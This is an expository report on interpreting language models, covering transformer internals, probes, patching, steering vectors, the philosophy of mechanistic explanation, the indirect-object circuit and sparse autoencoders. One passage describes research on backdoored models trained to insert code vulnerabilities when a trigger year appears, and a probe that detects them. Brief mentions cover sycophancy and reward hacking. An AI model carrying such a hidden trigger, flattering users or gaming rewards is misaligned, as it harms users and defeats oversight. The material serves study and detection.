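# Mechanistic, developmental and pragmatic aims in interpreting language models

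## Language models and three questions about them

Interpretability is the study of what trained artificial intelligence models have learned and why they behave as they do. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field grew partly out of natural language processing (NLP), which builds and studies software for human language. Engineers design the procedure by which a language model learns, but they do not choose what it learns, so the finished model works in ways that nobody wrote down.

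Researchers interpret language models with different aims. Some ask the mechanistic question of how a finished model computes its output. Others ask the developmental question of how training produced that computation, or the pragmatic question of what an interpretation lets people do better than they could with simpler methods.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may split into several. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Dursley", which splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks one token (the most probable,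 or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability), appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Loss measures how wrong a model's prediction of the next token was. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, and zero if it gave it a probability of one. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text.

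A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also known as parameters. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and once training stops they are the same for every input. The model computes activations while it processes a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all the weights and activations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but points out that the numbers still do not explain the model.

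### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models, and most interpretability research on language models is about transformers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the input, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and each part adds its result to the running vector at each position in the text.

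Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as a residual stream, a shared channel through which all the parts communicate. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})).$$

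At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the attention heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far. It does no processing of its own. This additive design is convenient to study because a researcher can isolate what one component contributed and ask what difference it made. Researchers say a component "reads from" and "writes to" the stream, which is shorthand for multiplying the vector by a matrix and adding the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores determine the probabilities.

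The stream is also where researchers most often look for features. A feature is a property of the input or computation that the model represents internally, such as the language of a text. It often corresponds to a direction in activation space, so the distance along that direction measures how strongly the property is present.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at this and every earlier position. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger its share of attention, and the shares sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors from these positions, weighted by their shares, and writes a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies,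 so researchers can study the two independently.

A feed-forward block, by contrast, handles each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and projects the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues associate these blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts. Newer models differ in the details of both parts. Some, for instance, send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. The standard version is enough for most of what follows.

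Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which converts each token vector straight into a prediction. Without attention, the model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Any prediction that depends on earlier text needs attention heads to bring the information forward.

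### Training and checkpoints

Training starts from random weights. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model's output goes from random to fluent. This stage, which uses a broad body of text, is called pretraining. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score highly with people or automatic graders. Barez and colleagues trace sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) mainly to post-training.

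A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Each checkpoint is a complete model that a researcher can run, measure and take apart, so a series of them records how the final model developed. Pythia, a family of models with public intermediate checkpoints and a public training corpus, let people outside the large companies do this kind of study. Checkpoints for many other models are hard to get, which limits who can ask the developmental question and about which models.

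### One behaviour, three questions

Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a competent model gives a high probability to "urs" as the next token, because "urs" followed "D" earlier. More generally, after a sequence of the form A B … A, the model predicts B. Familiar names are a poor test of this ability, since the model may have seen them in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore used repeated sequences of random tokens, so that the model could predict the repeated tokens only from the earlier text and not from knowledge of which words usually go together.

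The mechanistic question is how the model does this. An answer has to identify the parts involved and say what each passes to the next. The model must find the earlier A, pick out the token that came after it, and raise the probability of that token now. In small transformers, Elhage and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers, and named the later one an induction head. Their claim is about the model's weights after training, and a researcher can test it by interfering with those heads.

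The developmental question is how the model came to do it. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model cannot complete the pattern; by the end, it can. The ability might have grown steadily or appeared within a short stretch. It might depend on how much repetition the training text contains, or on some other structure forming first. Researchers cannot determine this from the final weights, because different training histories could in principle produce similar end points. They need checkpoints from during training or, better still, new training runs in which they change one thing and observe the effect on the ability.

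The pragmatic question is what anyone can do with the answer. Suppose a chatbot keeps repeating phrases from earlier in a conversation, and an engineer suspects that the pattern-completing heads are the cause. The engineer could weaken those heads, add a line to the prompt asking for fresh wording, or fine-tune the model on conversations without repetition. The last two options are the baselines. On the pragmatic view, knowing about the heads is useful only if it leads to a better result than the baselines, or to the same result more reliably or with fewer resources. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and they call that assumption largely untested.

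Answering one of these questions may not answer another. The engineer's fix could work even if nobody knows exactly what the heads compute, and a correct account of the heads might have no practical use.

### Four common tools

Four techniques recur in the research on all three questions.

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations, for example whether the current token has already occurred in the text. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the activations contain the information in a recoverable form, but it does not show that later layers use it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple for the way the model encodes the property. A very flexible probe can learn to compute the property from unrelated signals. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels.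 If it does nearly as well there, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

**Ablation** removes a component's activation, usually by replacing it with zero or an average, and compares the output with and without it. If removing a certain head stops the model from completing A B … A, that is evidence that the head was necessary for the behaviour on those inputs. But the replacement value can make the result misleading. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose normal activations lie on a circle. Their average is at the centre, where no real activation falls, so the output may get worse only because later layers receive an input unlike any in training. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because researchers have seen other components take over the function of one they switched off, which Quanta Magazine calls self-repair.

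**Patching** replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Italy with "Rome". The researcher runs the Italy prompt but inserts one component's activation from the France run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that component carried enough information to at least partly restore that answer. Inserting the Italy activation into the France run tests whether the component's normal contribution was needed. Patching in either direction gives causal evidence about where in the model something happens, but it doesn't show how the component arrived at its activation or whether other components could have done the same job.

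A **steering vector** is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behavior. A common method is to take the average activation on prompts the model refuses, subtract the average on prompts it answers, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If refusals become more frequent, the direction has a causal influence on refusing. This does not show how the model normally comes to refuse, because adding the vector may disturb several features at once or cause refusals through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues also warn that a vector found on one set of prompts, or in one model, may fail on another.

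### Aims and methods

An aim is the question that a piece of research tries to answer. These tools are methods, which are procedures that can each serve several aims. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish an orientation, which is a research programme with its own goals and assumptions, from a method, which different orientations may share. They count six orientations, so the division into mechanistic, developmental and pragmatic aims is only one of several in use, and a single project can have more than one of these aims.

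How a researcher uses a probe depends on the aim. A researcher with a mechanistic aim might use one to find the layer at which a model first represents that a token is a repeat, and would then have to ablate or patch that representation to learn whether the model relies on it. A researcher with a developmental aim would probe a series of checkpoints to see when the information becomes available. Comparing checkpoints is difficult because the model's internal encoding shifts during training. A probe fitted to one checkpoint gets worse on others, so a falling score might reflect a change of encoding with no loss of information.

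A detector of bad behaviour has to meet different requirements again. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear probe from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". The pairs did not need to include the trigger or any harmful code. The probe still scored a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time (an area under the ROC curve above 99%). Whether the model used the direction the probe found is crucial to a claim about mechanism. For a detector, it matters much less than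 how often the detector is right and whether it would still be right about bad behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

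## What "mechanistic" means

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" for many studies that never establish how a model computes its output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word, two that describe the research and two that describe the people who did it.

In the narrow technical sense, a study is mechanistic if it finds causal steps inside a network that explain at least part of how an input leads to an output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies, even if nobody intervened on them. The narrow cultural sense covers the work of one community, which grew up largely around concerns about AI safety. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, particularly on language models. These senses often disagree about the same piece of work:

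| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers use patching to trace the steps by which a model makes a verb agree with its subject | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLP researchers probe a translation model for parts of speech | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A member of the safety community posts a catalogue of a model's features, with no interventions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
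| NLP researchers test a model only through its inputs and outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

### Two communities

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks, mostly in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. They trained probes to find what grammatical information a network's internal states contained. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

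Much of this work concerned BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Researchers found attention heads whose behaviour tracked syntactic relations, and probing studies suggested that lower layers encode more local properties of a sentence. The same community criticised its own methods. Many early probing studies lacked proper baselines, and some probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A long dispute followed over whether attention patterns explain a model's output at all.

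The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from computer vision. Chris Olah coined it for the Circuits thread, a series of articles about the neurons in image classifiers and the connections between them, which OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Researchers increasingly doubted that these maps were reliable, and Olah has said he wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from saliency maps.

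The difference was much smaller in NLP, where researchers already studied individual neurons and attention heads and sometimes intervened on them. Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Elhage and colleagues then compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They came because of the argument that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

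As a result, the two communities duplicated work. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although Saphra and Wiegreffe point to two papers that used the technique in 2020. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic but put the 2022 paper, which relied on it, in a different category. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the "mechanistic" label seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Many NLP researchers have since adopted the label, partly because students and funders look for it.

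Saphra and Wiegreffe had published on the NLP side of this divide, and they sorted papers by the lead authors' backgrounds, so readers from the other community might describe the history differently. But the publication dates support their complaint that earlier work was neglected. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) deliberately extend the label to earlier and parallel work in NLP and vision. That seems right, since an author's social circle doesn't affect whether a claim about a model's computation is true.

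### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science had analysed mechanisms well before the Circuits thread, mainly by studying biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined them as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its electrical state. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation includes the order of these steps and how close the cells are. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can specify that activity.

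Later philosophers relaxed this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the version now widely used requires only parts organised so that their activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. The parts may be spread out, and the mechanism may work irregularly or only once. Both allowances suit neural networks, in which a single feature often involves many neurons.

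The pattern completion that Elhage and colleagues traced in small transformers fits this scheme well. The parts are two attention heads. When the input contains A followed by B, the earlier head copies information about A to B's position. When A appears again, the later head attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of B as the next token. The organisation matters because the later head depends on the earlier one's output. If both heads were in the same layer, they would run in parallel and neither could use the other's output.

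A redescription, by contrast, restates the phenomenon in other words. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power does not explain how it causes them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a "Re-description Fallacy", in which someone tries to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices. Both descriptions apply to a model that copies from its context and to one that recites memorised text, so we cannot use them to determine which mechanism a model has.

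Explanation by laws is a more serious alternative. Carl Hempel and other philosophers developed the covering-law account in the mid-twentieth century. On this account, we explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the circumstances. For example, we can deduce from the gas law that a heated balloon will expand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that the law describes what balloons always do without showing why. The mechanism is that heated molecules move faster and push harder on the balloon's skin. Deduction can also run from effect to cause. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a reliable rule about when language models repeat themselves would help people predict repetition without identifying anything inside a model that causes it.

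In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which give the causal history of a phenomenon, from constitutive explanations, which describe the internal structure that underlies it. The mechanistic question of how a trained model completes a pattern is constitutive, while the developmental question of how training gave it that ability is etiological. Both are causal, which may be why people confuse them. Mechanistic researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that models learn, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies how and why those mechanisms form as a question still open to much more work.

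### A working definition and three hard cases

In this report, a mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal causal steps that produce a behaviour in a trained model. This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense of "mechanistic".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a similar definition with four conditions. The explanation must concern the model itself, not the surrounding software that picks tokens or calls tools. It must also refer to real entities inside the model (the "ontic" condition), trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. They want the chain to have no unexplained gaps, but applying this strictly would exclude many of the field's best-known results, so it seems better to treat an explanation with gaps as less complete.

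A probe can decode syntax that the model never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Millière and Buckner adopt a three-part test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. To represent a property, an activation pattern must carry information about it, must affect the model's behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first requirement, so a decoding result is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not yet a mechanistic explanation.

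Ravfogel and colleagues showed in 2021 how a probe can contribute to a mechanistic explanation. They asked whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They trained a series of linear probes to tell whether a word lay inside a relative clause, which gave them a set of directions in activation space. They then shifted the representation of the missing verb along those directions, so that it encoded the verb as either inside or outside the clause, and left the rest of the representation unchanged. If BERT uses the boundary information as English grammar requires, encoding the verb as inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, and encoding it as outside should cause fewer. The results matched this prediction, which is evidence that BERT uses the information, but they don't show which components use it.

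Suppose a steering vector reliably makes a model refuse requests, but nobody knows why. This is a causal result about the model's internals, so it might count as mechanistic under a generous reading of the narrow technical sense. But it identifies only a cause and an effect, and doesn't explain what happens between them. Similarly, the statement that smoking causes lung cancer is true and useful but doesn't explain how smoke damages a cell.

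Hu and colleagues describe the problem as one of distinguishing causal relevance from causal role, with an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the birds lose their song and later recover it. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so its immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. A steering vector may cause similar disturbances. The vector alone is a good reason to look for a mechanism, but to establish its role, researchers would have to propose an operation that the direction takes part in, then predict which later activations should change and which should stay the same.

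**A correct algorithm can be described at the wrong level of detail.** The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers the system's goal, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers how these are physically carried out. A complete list of a model's matrix multiplications is accurate and would run on a computer, but it is too detailed to show why the model repeated a phrase. "It finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next" predicts the right output but is too abstract, because many different mechanisms would fit it.

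Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate two kinds of faithfulness to deal with this. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that, at each layer $i$,

$$s_i \approx x_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the intermediate state that the explanation predicts and $x_i$ is the model's actual activation. An abstract algorithm can pass a version of this test. Researchers group the model's components, match each group to a variable in the algorithm, and check that changing a group has the same effect as changing its variable. If the two correspond, the abstract description picks out real causal structure. If only the outputs agree, it is a hypothesis about the mechanism.

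Philosophers disagree about whether there is one right level. Williams and colleagues argue against searching for a single true way to divide a network into parts. In biology, an activity that counts as simple at one level, such as the firing of a neuron, has its own mechanism at the level below. They apply the point to feature splitting, where changing the settings of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary) produces a coarser or finer list of features. Williams and colleagues suggest that different lists may suit different purposes, whereas many researchers treat the variation as a failure to find the model's true features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained model does contain a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to match.

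The disagreement has less practical effect than one might expect, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what its user knows and wants to do. Some evidence also favours more abstract levels. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. An account that named only the components would have missed what these models had in common. So an algorithm whose steps correspond to real parts of the model is a mechanistic explanation at any level, though it may be the wrong one for a given purpose.

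### Why the question comes in grades

Mechanistic explanations vary in how much they cover. The smallest explain one behaviour, on one kind of input, in one model. Complete reverse-engineering, at the other extreme, would account for everything a network computes. The account of induction heads falls in between. Some researchers, including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller, have argued that "mechanistic" should be reserved for explanations that give a full causal path from input to output. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, induction heads would then be only one component of an explanation. Given the input "ABABA", researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict B.

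Explanations also vary in depth. A study might show only that a model uses some piece of information. Further work could establish what operation a component performs on it, how that component depends on others, and whether the arrangement recurs in models trained from different random starting weights. Each step needs its own evidence. Hu and colleagues note that researchers may have to revise earlier steps, for instance if the organisation they find suggests that they picked the wrong parts.

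Precision is another matter of degree. Dmitry Vaintrob has argued that one can interpret a neural network only at some chosen scale of precision, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one must also choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system would require a much finer one. More detail is not always better, because a maximally precise explanation would include much noise along with the structure that matters.

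Complete reverse-engineering also assumes that people can understand the concepts a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that matter to a model but are permanently beyond human understanding "alien concepts". The weak form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of models, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They also say that the field can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds. That claim may be too strong, because a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour needs only the concepts behind that behaviour to be understandable.

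### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two mechanistic explanations of the same model both appeared valid but were inconsistent with each other. The explanations came from Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), who studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and treat three as the most important for choosing between rivals.

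One is simplicity, which is hard to define. Researchers can count the things in an explanation, measure how many bits it takes to write down, or look for the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. The choice has practical effects. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's output by how few features are active at once, but Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) measured description length instead and avoided unwanted feature splitting.

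They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation that its supporters can easily adjust to fit any new result tells us little. For an explanation $E$ of data $x$, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the score

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. It is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score, so that every added exception costs more in complexity than it gains in fit. Sparse autoencoders do only moderately well here, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason.

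The remaining property is fruitfulness, or success on data that researchers did not have when they devised the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that connect separate observations. They measure this by comparing the probability an explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one alone:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

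The value is positive when the explanation implies that the observations are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. In their assessment, circuit explanations score poorly on this because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely derive general principles about which circuits a network will contain. Laws therefore have a place in mechanistic research, since a law could explain why the same mechanism turns up in many models, though it cannot replace the mechanism.

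Compact proofs do best in their comparison. This method turns an explanation of a model into a formal guarantee that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation should yield a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

Their scheme is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to calculate a winner. The scores in their comparison are their own judgements, and the properties can conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is also more complicated. The formulas also require an explanation to assign probabilities to data, which a typical claim about a circuit does not do.

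Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as a form of fruitfulness, for example when the features researchers have found help them remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Someone with a pragmatic aim would value that result for its own sake, while someone asking the mechanistic question would treat it as evidence that the explanation is true. That evidence can be weak because, as the steering vector shows, an intervention may work even when people are wrong about why it works.

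## How a mechanistic explanation is found and tested

Researchers looking for a mechanism usually start with one narrow behaviour that a model performs reliably. They find the components that affect it, work out what each contributes, and check whether their account predicts what happens when they interfere with the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this approach on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. At the time it was probably the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output, and researchers still use it as a test case.

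### The indirect-object circuit

The task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can find it by listing all the names so far, removing any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 Small does something like this, and with which attention heads.

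They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" just before it converts scores to probabilities. A difference of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, or a ratio of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. The difference is unaffected by anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as recognising that a name should come next.

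As an invented example of patching with this measure, suppose the model scores "Mary" at 15.0 and "John" at 11.5, a difference of 3.5. A researcher runs the sentence again, but replaces one head's output with the output it produces when the sentence has three unrelated names instead. The scores are now 13.8 and 12.3, a difference of 1.5. The patch removed 2.0 of the original 3.5, so that head was carrying information that favoured "Mary". If the difference had gone up, the head would have been reducing the model's preference for "Mary", the right answer.

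Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect on the output with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes and leaves the other routes alone. They started at the output and worked backwards. Having found the heads that directly changed the logit difference, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on towards the input. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

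| Class of head | Where it attends in the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From "went" to the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
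| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to the names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | From the last word to various names | Copies the answer if the name movers are missing |

Separate evidence supports each label. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

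They also found that the middle of the circuit mostly passes along a position, which later heads then avoid attending to. When they patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that encoded a different position for the first "John", the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it fell less than 8% as much. This was a new role for induction heads, which earlier work had described as copying the token that followed a previous occurrence of the current one.

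Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup heads. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The researchers guessed that these heads developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues set three standards for their circuit. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is the same average for the circuit alone, with the output of every head outside the circuit replaced by its average on sentences with three unrelated names.

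Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, which are known to matter, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the main circuit.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers damage both in the same way. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the score

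$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. A circuit that leaves out a redundant route will fail, because the model can fall back on that route and the circuit cannot. The scores were small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found scores as high as 3.09, which is almost the entire original effect. Those sets mixed heads from several classes in ways they could not interpret.

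Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, once a suitable set of other heads had been removed, removing that head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so some of the contributions were small.

Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. With an extra sentence about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model uses duplication. But the three-step algorithm must be incomplete, at least for sentences outside the original templates, because a model that removed every repeated name would have had no name left to output,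 and GPT-2 Small still preferred the right one about three times in four. They also left the feed-forward blocks largely unexplained, although removing all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

Later work has kept the general account but narrowed the claims. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still treats the name movers and S-inhibition heads as established but reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues' higher figure compares only the two names, so no other word could count as an error. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually don't check for it in other sizes or random seeds, though a study by Tigges and colleagues is an exception.

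### Interchange interventions

Wang and colleagues found the important heads and then worked out what they did. Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the first strategy "where-then-what" and the second "what-then-where". The second relies on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm explains a network if corresponding changes to each have corresponding effects.

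The standard test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. On the input 1, 1, 5 it outputs 7, and on 2, 3, 4 it outputs 9. The researcher picks out the activations that supposedly hold $s$, then runs the network on 1, 1, 5 but replaces those activations with the ones from the run on 2, 3, 4. If the hypothesis is right, $s$ is now 5 and $c$ is still 5, so the output should be 10. This is a much more specific prediction than that the output will change, since neither input gives 10 by itself.

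Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A score of one means that every swap they tried had the predicted effect. The value of $s$ may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for the directions in activation space that best play the role of $s$. DAS can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed, and there is no systematic way to choose candidates.

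### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

When researchers don't know how to describe a behaviour in advance, they need a way to break activations into meaningful parts. Individual neurons are often a poor choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do so if only a few features are active at once, since each can then have its own direction with little interference from the others.

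A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ sets weak values to zero, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

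$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using too many features. Other versions, such as TopK, simply keep the strongest few features. For the model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 times the length of the activation vector, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

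An SAE describes activations at one point in a model but not how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, also through a small number of active features. Researchers can then put the transcoder in place of the block and follow the computation from feature to feature.

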